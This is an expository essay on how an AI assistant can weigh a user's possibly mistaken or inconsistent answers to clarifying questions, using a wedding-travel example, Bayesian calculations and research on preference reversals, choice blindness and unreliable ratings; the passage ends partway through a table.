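# When the answers to an agent's clarifying questions are unreliable or inconsistent

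## The problem: an agent asks, and the answer may be wrong

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking travel, buying things or editing files. Requests usually leave something out, so the agent has to guess the missing detail or ask about it. Asking is often the safe choice, but people mistype, misread questions, get facts wrong and change their minds. When an answer conflicts with other information the agent has about the person, the agent has to decide how much to rely on the answer.

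Suppose a user asks her software assistant to arrange travel to her sister's wedding, which is on her calendar for Saturday 12 June. The assistant asks which day she wants to arrive, and she answers "Sunday the 13th". If it books that date, she will miss the ceremony. The user is the principal, meaning the person the agent acts for. Her request and her calendar both suggest that she wants to be there on Saturday. That is her evident goal, meaning what the principal wants according to all the evidence other than the answer in question.

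### Four ways to respond

The agent can re-query, asking about the arrival day again in the same or different words. It can defer to her and book the Sunday flight, even though it would have chosen otherwise. It can hold, taking no irreversible step until the conflict is settled. Or it can override her answer and book a flight that lands before the ceremony, based on its own estimate of what she wants.

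Asking again needlessly takes a few seconds and a little of the user's patience, and these add up. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) had people find a product in an online catalogue by answering a system's yes-or-no questions. In one version, the system corrected users' mistakes behind the scenes, and they answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with 14% giving tiredness as their reason for stopping. In the other version, the system used their actual answers, and the figures were 21 questions and 34%.

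If the agent defers to a mistaken answer, she misses the ceremony. She might spot the wrong date on the confirmation, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with an assistant's recommendations. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing each recommendation. Two in three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the brief. People who had answered questions spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They accepted a fault more often when it lay in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Her case differs because the planted mistakes were the assistant's, not the users'. Still, a Sunday booking would be a similar fault, since it would match her latest answer but break the requirement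 behind it.

If the agent holds off on booking, fares can rise, the last seat can sell, and if nobody can reach the user, she may miss the trip altogether. If it overrides her answer and books Friday when she did mean Sunday, she has a ticket she does not want, and a program has made a decision that was hers to make. How bad this is depends a good deal on whether she can undo it: a refundable Friday ticket is a much smaller mistake than a missed wedding. OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, relies on a similar comparison. The assistant should usually attempt the task and say what would help it do better, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, as they might be with a financial transaction. That rule covers whether to ask, but in the wedding case the agent has already asked and received an answer.

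### From true answers to evidence

Most research on asking questions has assumed that the answers are true. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, a program picks the examples that a person should label. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe its conventional set-up in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* as having an "oracle" who never errs. This assumption is convenient because a true answer rules possibilities out for good, which leaves only the problem of choosing good questions. It also lets researchers test a system on a simulated user without recruiting anyone. Many tests of current agents still rely on truthful answers. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that simulated users tend to be cooperative and truthful, and a manual check of 312 simulated replies in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found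 only four wrong.

Real people do worse, though how much worse varies with the setting. Totakura and colleagues paid online workers to sort texts into four to six categories. Their average accuracy was 74% for news stories, 79% for consumer complaints and 56% for film genres. In the study by Zou and colleagues, participants had just read a description of the product they were looking for, but 17% of their answers contradicted it in one version and 12% in the other. *Learning to Ask* (2024) reports 12% from a similar experiment, but *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports only 1.5%.

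All three shopping studies marked answers against a product description, so they don't measure how often people misstate what they themselves want. They do suggest that an agent should not assume an error rate of zero, or borrow a figure from some other setting. (The error rate is the probability that an answer differs from the one the principal would give if informed and attentive.)

An agent that allows for error needs a way to combine the answer with its other evidence. The usual approach is to assign a probability to each thing the user might want. Say that before asking, the assistant gives 95% to "she wants to arrive in time for the ceremony" and 5% to "she wants to arrive on Sunday".

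Bayes' rule then gives the revised belief. The agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of hearing this answer if that possibility were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(goal | answer) ∝ P(goal) × P(answer | goal)

Suppose that of 1,000 users in this position, 950 want to be at the ceremony and 50 want Sunday. If 10% of each group answer wrongly, 95 of the first group and 45 of the second say "Sunday". Only 45 of those 140 users, or 32%, mean it. The answer raises the assistant's belief that she wants Sunday from 5% to 32%, but it is still more likely to be a mistake than not. With an error rate of zero, nobody would say "Sunday" by mistake, and the assistant would be certain that she wants to miss the wedding. The figures are invented, but the contrast between the two error rates does not depend on them.

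In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a working assistant along these lines. It keeps a weighted list of guesses about the user's intent, revises the weights as messages come in, and asks a question only when it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the burden of asking. In their tests, a language model plays the user and is given the user's intent in advance, so its replies simulate a user who knows what they want.

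The theory this assistant draws on has the same premise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, which is written as θ. Both players start out knowing the probability of each value of θ, and the robot learns more about θ by watching what the human does.

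In their small example, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third, and the robot knows this. When the robot sees two staples, it rules out values of θ from one third upward. Its average estimate of θ falls to one sixth, so it makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

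If a human with θ = 0.9, who much prefers paperclips, makes two staples by accident, the robot rules out the true value of θ and makes 90 staples. These are worth 9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. The framework can handle this kind of accident if the robot's model of the human includes a chance of error. It has more trouble with a human who does not know θ, or whose θ changes during the game, because in the 2016 definition the human observes θ and θ stays fixed. Recent work such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective.

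### Six explanations for one answer

Using a single error rate in Bayes' rule treats every wrong answer as the same kind of accident. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that this is misleading because people make systematic errors. If a program watches someone smoke every day and treats departures from that person's real wishes as random noise, it will conclude that the person values smoking, even if they badly want to quit. So the agent needs some idea of why she said "Sunday the 13th", as well as how likely it is that she meant it. There are at least six possible reasons.

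She may have made a **slip**, which *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines as an action other than the one the person intended. The definition excludes errors in choosing the goal itself. In one of Norman's examples, a driver means to go to the fish store but follows the familiar route home. The user might have had Friday the 11th in mind and typed Sunday the 13th. A stray keystroke is less likely because the weekday and date agree; a mismatch such as "Saturday the 13th" would have been more suspicious. People catch many of their slips as they make them, so briefly asking again and showing her what she typed will probably be enough.

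She may also have **misread the question**, taking "arrive" to mean arriving back home. People quite often answer the question they expected. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, asked 98 students questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who took them. The students answered as if nothing were wrong 49% of the time, although they could choose "can't say" and had been warned that some questions had no answer. In further experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the effect only slightly. Urging the user to read carefully therefore probably won't help much, and repeating the same words invites the same misreading. The agent would do better to ask whether she wants to reach the wedding town the day after the ceremony, which points out what she overlooked. If she sounds unsure, that may be a slight clue too,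 since Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, found that people who missed the swapped word were less confident in their answers, even when they had to respond in a hurry.

A **false belief** about the facts is different, because the answer can be sensible given what she believes. If she thinks the wedding is on Sunday, she will say "Sunday" however the agent words the question. Evans and colleagues show how hard it can be to recognise a false belief from behaviour alone. In their example, a roundabout route past several restaurants fits a person avoiding a tempting donut shop, a person wandering more or less at random, and a person who wants noodles and doesn't know that the noodle shop is closed. This user needs the correct date, but the agent should check it first because the calendar could be wrong. An invitation in her inbox would confirm it. *Uncovering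 Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a closely related failure, in which agents accept a user's description of a device without checking it, even though they have a tool that could.

It is also possible that she had no view about the arrival day until the agent asked, and **made up a preference on the spot**. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argues that people often form their preferences while answering, which is why equivalent ways of asking can reverse them. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tries to separate settled preferences from newly formed ones in a simulated shopping task, with ten questions about a sweater's features. It counts a preference as settled if people answered directly, and as newly formed if they could state it only after seeing further material. If the user's "Sunday" is newly formed, there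 is no earlier, truer answer for the agent to recover by asking again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns training AI on people's ratings, makes the related point that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may simply have a weak preference. The agent does better to explain what follows from each day, including the missed ceremony, and then defer to her decision.

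She may have had a real **change of mind**. Perhaps the sisters have quarrelled, and she now wants only to see her parents on Sunday. In that case her answer is the best evidence available and the calendar is out of date. The agent should defer to her, perhaps after confirming once, and she owes it no explanation. Some changes of mind are harder to interpret. Evans and colleagues model people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but who take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. If the user has dropped the ceremony only because the Friday flight leaves at dawn, and would regret it by Sunday, either her old plan or her latest choice could arguably be what she really wants.

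The sixth possibility is that **the answer is right and the agent has misjudged the goal**. Saturday's entry might be a registry-office ceremony with two witnesses, and the family party might start on Sunday evening. Nothing has changed on her side, and she has made no mistake. The agent should revise its own estimate and ask an open question, such as what is happening on Sunday, because a yes-or-no question based on its mistaken estimate may never reveal the party.

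Robots that learn from people run into the same difficulty. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot that measures how well the goals it can represent explain a person's input, and learns less from input that none of them explains. This protects it from drawing confident but wrong conclusions, but it also means the robot learns least when the person is correcting it about something missing from its list of goals. The method also doesn't distinguish a flawed list of goals from a flawed model of how people behave. Similarly, the 5% that the travel assistant initially gave to Sunday may reflect what she wants, or only that the assistant didn't know about the party.

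## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The Bayesian calculation for the wedding trip assumes that the user already wants something and that she reports it in her answer, with some chance of error. That is probably fine for a wish as firm as attending a sister's wedding. It is less safe for smaller matters, such as which of two hotels she prefers or how much extra she would pay for a direct flight, because how the agent asks can determine what she says. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with simple bets, because the experimenters could calculate each bet's average payoff.

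### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Take two bets played for points, which convert into money afterwards. The safe bet wins 400 points with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses 100. The long shot wins 1,600 points with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses 150. Their average payoffs are almost the same:

Safe bet: 35/36 × 400 − 1/36 × 100 ≈ 386 points

Long shot: 11/36 × 1,600 − 25/36 × 150 ≈ 385 points

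A person could reasonably prefer either the safe bet or the long shot. But standard theories of choice imply that people should ask a higher price to give up the bet they would rather play. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people would break this rule. Their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to the probabilities when they choose between bets, and mostly to the amounts when they name a price. If so, the same person might choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Preferring A to B when asked one way and B to A when asked another is called a preference reversal.

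In their first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each of several similar pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. No money changed hands. Of the 173, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen the safe one. In a second experiment, participants named the highest price they would pay to play each bet, and a third used real winnings. The percentages below are calculated from the published frequencies.

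| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Winnings | Chose safe bet, then priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, then priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Indifference does not seem to explain the result. Students in the first experiment rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they did not. Haste does not seem to explain it either. In the third experiment, which included the 35/36 pair, each student was trained individually, gave every choice and every price three times, and was reminded of the first two answers before giving a final one. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed at least once.

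In a transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic kept from that experiment, one student chose the safe bet over the long shot three times out of three. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When the experimenter suggested lowering the last price, he objected that the bet was not worth less than that. An agent that averaged his prices for the long shot would get 567 points and conclude, with growing confidence, that he would rather play the long shot. If his prices are wrong, the error is persistent, meaning it returns when the same question is repeated.

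Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether unreliable answers alone could produce their results. In their model, a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, whether choosing or pricing, and reports the opposite preference at a fixed rate that can differ between the two tasks. They solved for *p*(1 − *p*) from how often each combination of choice and price occurred. That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of *p* fits. The closest fit is *p* = 0.5, where both kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, however, the kind they had predicted made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1%.

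### Attempts to explain it away

Students playing for points might not care enough about their answers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with casino patrons in Las Vegas. The patrons reversed their preferences too, including on bets that would lose them money on average.

The effect mattered more to economists, because their theories assume that a person's preferences do not depend on how they are measured. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, expected the effect to disappear, or at least shrink a lot, under real payment and stricter controls, but it did neither. By their measure, reversals were more common when people played for money, although later theoretical work has questioned whether that measure supports the comparison.

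This left open whether people's choices are circular, so that no ranking could fit them, or whether the choices are orderly but the prices don't match them. In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding a sure sum of money to the comparison.

Suppose the experimenter offers the student a sure 450 points, which lies between his prices for the two bets. Based on those prices, he should take the long shot over the 450 and the 450 over the safe bet. If he does, his choices are circular, because he also takes the safe bet over the long shot. Judged by his own choices, he priced the long shot too high if he takes the 450 over it, and he priced the safe bet too low if he takes it over the 450.

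Tversky and colleagues found that the main cause of the effect was overpricing of the long shot. Circular choices accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of it, according to *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017). Loomes and Pogrebna had two reservations about Tversky and colleagues' method. It rewarded people for putting their prices in the right order, which gave them no reason to get the amounts right. It also used only a few preset sums, so it could miss circular choices that appeared at other sums.

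In their own main experiment, which was much more thorough, they gave 184 people a safe bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times per sum. The sum at which someone switched from the bet to the sure money gave a value for the bet based on choices alone. The same people also priced each bet directly, using a slider that always started at zero and instructions that didn't mention buying or selling.

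When people priced the bets directly, 117 of them chose the safe bet but valued the long shot more, and one did the opposite. When the values were taken from their choices, the numbers were 12 and one. The average value of the long shot was £18.32 by direct pricing and £6.55 by choices, while the safe bet averaged £8.87 and £8.18. Eighty-five people priced the long shot above £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet took the safe bet all eight times they had the choice.

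So the original result holds up well, and the problem is mostly in the prices. Unlike Tversky and colleagues, Loomes and Pogrebna found that people slightly overpriced the safe bet as well.

### Why a price and a choice come apart

Tversky and colleagues' explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is an amount of money, so the amount to be won gets more weight in pricing than in choosing, which favours the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier suggested more specifically that people start from the winning amount and adjust down too little for the risk. Their second experiment offers some support. Across 49 pairs of bets, the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55). The same ratio had almost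 no correlation with how many people chose the safe bet (−0.03).

Another explanation relies only on uncertainty. Someone who isn't sure what a bet is worth can defend any price between its lowest and highest payoff, and that range reaches much higher for a long shot that pays £50 than for a safe bet that pays £12. People who are unsure will therefore overprice long shots more often than safe bets, even if nothing draws their attention to the money. Loomes and Pogrebna credit this idea to MacCrimmon and Smith, and mention a later experiment with some evidence for it. Scale compatibility could also be true alongside it. The idea fits Loomes and Pogrebna's finding that a typical person's four prices for the long shot varied about five times as much as their four for the safe bet.

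The prominence effect concerns the choice half of the reversal. People choosing between options tend to favour the one that is better on whatever they consider most important, perhaps because this gives them an easy reason. When they have to name an amount that would make two options equally good, they trade the features off more evenly. A traveller who cares most about arriving on time might choose a direct flight over a connecting one that costs £120 less. But if asked how much extra a direct flight is worth to her, she might say £80. An agent would therefore book the direct flight if it asked her to choose, but the connecting one if it asked her for an amount.

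Finally, answers can depend on whether people see the options together. The psychologist Christopher Hsee used the example of two second-hand dictionaries, one in perfect condition and the other with a torn cover but twice as many entries. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the intact one, but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. The number of entries is hard to judge without a comparison, while anyone can see that a cover is torn. Scale compatibility can't explain this case, because both groups answered in money. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants described something similar, saying that when he saw the long shot alone, "my assessment of what it was worth to me, you know, changed".

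In the bet experiments, people usually choose between two bets side by side but price them one at a time, so the tasks differ both in the form of the answer and in whether people compare the bets. Loomes and Pogrebna's results help a little to separate these two differences. They had people choose between a bet and a sure sum. Like pricing, this task involved an amount of money and left out the other bet, yet reversals nearly vanished. This suggests that, at least with bets, having to produce a number causes most of the reversals.

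### What makes reversals rarer

Asking for buying prices instead of selling prices reduced the predicted reversals in 1971, though the opposite kind became more common. A harsher method is to make people lose points for their reversals. Someone who prices the long shot at 550 points but would rather play the safe bet can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, then buys the safe bet back for 401. He is left with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

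*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment in which Chu and Chu made participants who reversed their preferences go through the resulting losing trades. The participants soon stopped reversing, even with new pairs of bets. In a later study by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the lesson carried over to imaginary choices about outdoor experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots.

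People may have learned only that putting a high price on a long shot gets them into trouble, rather than discovering what they had wanted all along. That rule is useful whatever their preferences are. Loomes and colleagues also point out that hardly anyone meets a money pump in ordinary life, outside confidence tricks. A travel assistant's user certainly doesn't, so the assistant can't count on her having learned this lesson.

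Ordinary trading experience has much less effect. Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell a safe bet and a long shot in auctions. Each auction had six rounds, and after every round the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. Based on selling prices, 49 students made the usual reversal in the first round and 10 made the opposite one. By the sixth round, 42 made the usual reversal and 19 the opposite one. The reversals were more evenly split between the two directions, but the total had risen slightly, from 59 to 61. The results based on buying prices hardly changed.

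An earlier auction experiment by Cox and Grether found a larger improvement. However, its participants moved their selling prices towards the market prices they had just seen, even though those prices had no bearing on what a bet was worth to them. In that kind of auction the market price is lower than most people's asking prices, so copying it lowers the price of the long shot in particular and makes reversals rarer. Similarly, an agent might show a user what other travellers usually pay before asking about her budget, and her answers could become more consistent simply because she has copied that figure.

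### Repeating an identical question

These experiments all change the question, but people's answers also vary when the question stays the same. In Loomes and Pogrebna's study, each person made the direct choice between the two bets eight times, with other questions in between. Of the 184 people, 40 (22%) changed their answer at least once. The chance that two randomly picked answers from the same person differ works out to about 8.5% on average. In the paper's first experiment, which had 101 people and slightly different bets, the figure is about 9%.

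These changes happen mostly when the options are close in value. Loomes and Pogrebna describe one participant in Mosteller and Nogee's 1951 experiment, who could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. He always refused when the possible prize was 5 or 7 cents, and always accepted when it was 16 cents. At prizes in between, he accepted between 7% and 93% of the time, more often as the prize grew. An agent that asked him only once at one of those prizes would have learned little from his answer.

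An agent could largely overcome an 8.5% chance of a different answer by asking a few more times. Changing the form of the question had a much larger effect on the same people, with 117 of the 184 (64%) reversing between choosing and pricing. Consistent choices did not protect against this, as 102 of the 117 had chosen the safe bet on all eight occasions. A user who answers the same question the same way every time may still answer differently when asked a question that should be equivalent.

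The 8.5% figure probably shouldn't be applied to other settings. The bets were simple, real money depended on the answers, and people made all eight choices in one session of about an hour or less, so they could have remembered some of their earlier answers.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People may not know their own preferences well enough to notice when someone gives them the wrong option. The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall tested this with photographs of faces. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. This is known as choice blindness. With moral and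 political opinions, people noticed more often, in a third to a half of cases.

Wu ran the same test with people rating AI responses. Fifty online workers read pairs of responses and selected the better one in each. Four times per person, on the next page, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. The workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One pair explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A worker chose the response that linked the name to the planet Venus, but when shown the other, which said that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

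This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The second page showed only one response, so workers had to rely on their memory of two unfamiliar texts, and a person can have good reasons for a choice and forget them a minute later. Some of the justifications matched the response the worker had originally chosen. Nine workers who flagged none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of those who stayed silent had noticed it.

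The experiment does undermine the use of reasons to check an answer. Suppose the travel assistant misrecords "Friday" as "Sunday" and asks the user why she wants to arrive on Sunday. If she replies that the flights are quieter then, her reply is weaker evidence than it seems that she wants Sunday. Her failure to object to a wrong summary is similarly weak evidence that she agrees with it, particularly if she cared little about the matter.

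Wu then measured how much wrong labels would harm a reward model, a program that learns from such choices to score AI responses. As the share of deliberately flipped labels rose, the gap between the model's scores for better and worse responses shrank. The gap halved at 16% wrong labels in a small model and at 33% in a larger one. The usual accuracy measure barely changed, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of labels were wrong. Flipping labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than flipping them on clear ones. These results are separate from the 91% in the first experiment, where the swap came after the worker had chosen, so the original label could have been good.

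### Answers with no opinion behind them

Some answers may not express any preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared what the same people said about political issues in surveys months apart, and on several issues their answers were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option changes the distribution of survey answers a lot.

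Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same thing in two collections of ratings of AI conversations. In one collection, some people had by chance rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored "Hello" and its polite reply at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A real opinion of the exchange is unlikely to produce such different scores.

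The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, because the content gave people little to have a view about, and another 14 as constructed preferences, made up on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The classification rests on the researchers' reading of the content, and because every case was chosen for being inconsistent, the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are.

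In the second collection, people rated the harmfulness of requests with similar meanings but different wording. For requests the researchers judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdowns. A careless reader could take the second for an ordinary engineering question, so misreading may explain the difference just as well as a constructed preference does.

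In a different calculation, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests, their most quoted figure. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, though. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the difference.

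Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as the explanation. They accept that a sufficiently detailed statistical model of error, with separate error rates for each person and each question, could account for all the inconsistencies. But they argue that such a model still assumes there is an attitude to recover, and for the greeting there may be none. That seems right to me as a matter of logic, but an agent must still tell a non-attitude from a very noisy attitude, and a handful of answers will rarely be enough to do so.

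### Is there a stable preference underneath?

Many economists would resist the idea that people make up their preferences on the spot. They think people have consistent preferences that don't depend on how they are asked, but make mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, and that experience with real consequences gradually removes these mistakes. Loomes and colleagues set out this view in order to test it.

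There is a good deal to be said for this. Choices in Loomes and Pogrebna's study were mostly consistent with one another, and only 13 of 184 people reversed when the researchers worked out values from choices alone. Random variation can also look systematic when it isn't. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are evenly split between a safe bet and a long shot, and who value both at the same sure sum. The experimenter happens to offer a somewhat higher sum. At that sum, each person has a 27% chance of picking the long shot over the money and a 7% chance of picking the safe bet over it, because opinions about the long shot are vaguer. The chance of a circle in the usual direction is then

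0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 ≈ 12.6%

and the chance of a circle in the opposite direction is

0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 2.6%

An experimenter would see about 12 people whose choices cycle in one direction and three whose choices cycle in the other, and might well report a systematic bias even though everyone's underlying preferences are consistent.

This argument can explain circular choices, but not the prices. If a price were just a person's true value plus noise, people who valued the long shot highly in their choices should also have priced it highly. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.165. Yet when the same people priced two different long shots, the correlation between the prices was 0.915. So people are consistent in how they price bets and in how they choose between them, but the two are only weakly related. The auctions support this, since the number of reversals was about the same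 after six rounds of feedback.

Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as their baseline for convenience, but decline to say whether choices or prices reveal a person's true preference. I think they are right not to assume that choices reveal it and prices distort it. An error rate only makes sense if a person has a single answer they would give when informed and attentive, and most of the 14 students in 1971 gave two answers even though they were about as informed and attentive as anyone could make them.

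Of these findings, the 8.5% disagreement between repeated choices is the most likely to be random error. The overpricing of long shots is systematic, and it counts as an error only if prices are judged against choices. The greeting scored at 10, 50 and 100 is the strongest case for there being no true answer. Choice blindness is harder to classify, because poor memory could cause it even in people who had clear preferences when they chose.

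The user with the wedding on Saturday almost certainly has a settled view about being at the ceremony, and the wording of a question is unlikely to change it. Her answer of "Sunday the 13th" therefore looks more like a slip, a misreading or news the assistant hasn't heard. She may be less settled on whether to land on Friday night or early on Saturday. If the assistant shows her both flights, she may choose the Friday one for safety, but if it asks what an extra night in a hotel is worth to her, she could just as sincerely name a figure too low to justify that flight.

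## Weighing an answer against what the user evidently wants

The first calculation for the wedding trip used a single error rate of 10%, whatever the user wanted. Using separate figures for users who want Sunday and users who don't is more realistic, because someone who wants to be at the ceremony can answer wrongly in several ways, and only some result in the answer "Sunday".

The assistant again starts with a 5% chance that she really wants to arrive on Sunday. If she does, suppose that she says so with probability 0.9. If she doesn't, she says it by mistake with probability 0.05. The answer can then come about in two ways:

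She wants Sunday and says so: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

She doesn't want Sunday but says it: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

The total chance of hearing "Sunday" is 0.0925, so the revised belief that she means it is

0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 0.49

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the answer, the odds are 19 to 1 against her wanting Sunday. Someone who wants Sunday is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely to say it as someone who doesn't, so the odds become 19 to 18 against. Statisticians call the 18 a likelihood ratio. It measures how strong the answer is as evidence, separately from what the agent believed beforehand.

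### When to follow the answer without checking

At 49%, the assistant has almost no idea which day is right. Suppose missing the ceremony would be a loss of 100 units for her, an unwanted Friday ticket a loss of 20, and a quick question a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.51 × 100, or 51, if the assistant books Sunday, and 0.49 × 20, or about 10, if it ignores her answer and books Friday. Ignoring her does better only because a missed wedding is so much worse than a wasted ticket. Both are poor choices when a question would lose only 1 unit and would probably settle the matter.

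Other starting beliefs and error rates give very different results. The table shows the chance that she means "Sunday" after she says it, with the 0.9 held fixed.

| Belief in "Sunday" before the answer | Says it by mistake 20% of the time | 5% of the time | 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 19% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

The bottom row fits an ordinary choice, such as which of two similar hotels she would like. The assistant starts with no strong expectation, and at the middle error rate her answer raises its confidence to 95%. Since a mistake would also do little harm, it should book the hotel she names.

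The assistant needs to be far more certain about the wedding. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as having to answer a question that would certainly catch it, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. To get from 5% to 99%, it would need a likelihood ratio of 99 × 19 = 1,881. She would have to say "Sunday" by accident less than about once in 1,900 times, and the shoppers in the earlier studies contradicted a description they had just read far more often than that. The same answer could be enough if the assistant were more confident to begin with. Had she written last week that she was skipping the ceremony, the assistant might have started at 90%, and her answer would take it to 99.4%.

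### An unexpected answer as a warning

The 0.0925 in the calculation is the probability the assistant gave to hearing "Sunday" before she replied. If an agent hears an answer that it thought had less than a one in ten chance, it has a reason to check before acting, even if it doesn't yet know what went wrong.

The assistant should doubt an answer if it was much less likely than the others she could have given, but low probability alone is not a good reason. If the assistant asks which of 40 hotels she prefers and has no idea which she will choose, every answer has a 2.5% chance and none is suspicious. "Sunday", however, had a 9% chance, while arriving in time for the ceremony had most of the remaining probability.

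The surprise may also be the agent's own fault. Over many conversations, answers to which it assigns a 9% chance should turn up about 9% of the time. If users give them 30% of the time, the agent either expects the wrong things or underestimates how often people make mistakes.

There is some reason to doubt the agent's expectations. The easiest way to get the 5% is to ask the language model how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in them. The study measured agents' confidence in their own work, not in what a user wants, but an agent that misjudges the first could easily misjudge the second.

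### Which explanation fits best

So far the assistant has considered only whether she means "Sunday". To choose its next step, it also needs to know why she might have said it. The next table divides the same probabilities among five of the explanations introduced earlier. It leaves out the possibility that she made up a preference on the spot, which is unlikely for a sister's wedding. The individual figures are again invented.

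| Explanation | Chance of this and of hearing "Sunday" | Share after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| She made a slip | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 10% |
| She misread the question | 0.95 × 0.025 = 0.0238 | 26% |
| She has the wedding date wrong | 0.95 × 0.015 = 0.0143 | 15% |
| She has changed her mind | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0180 | 19% |
| The agent has misjudged the goal | 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.0270 | 29% |

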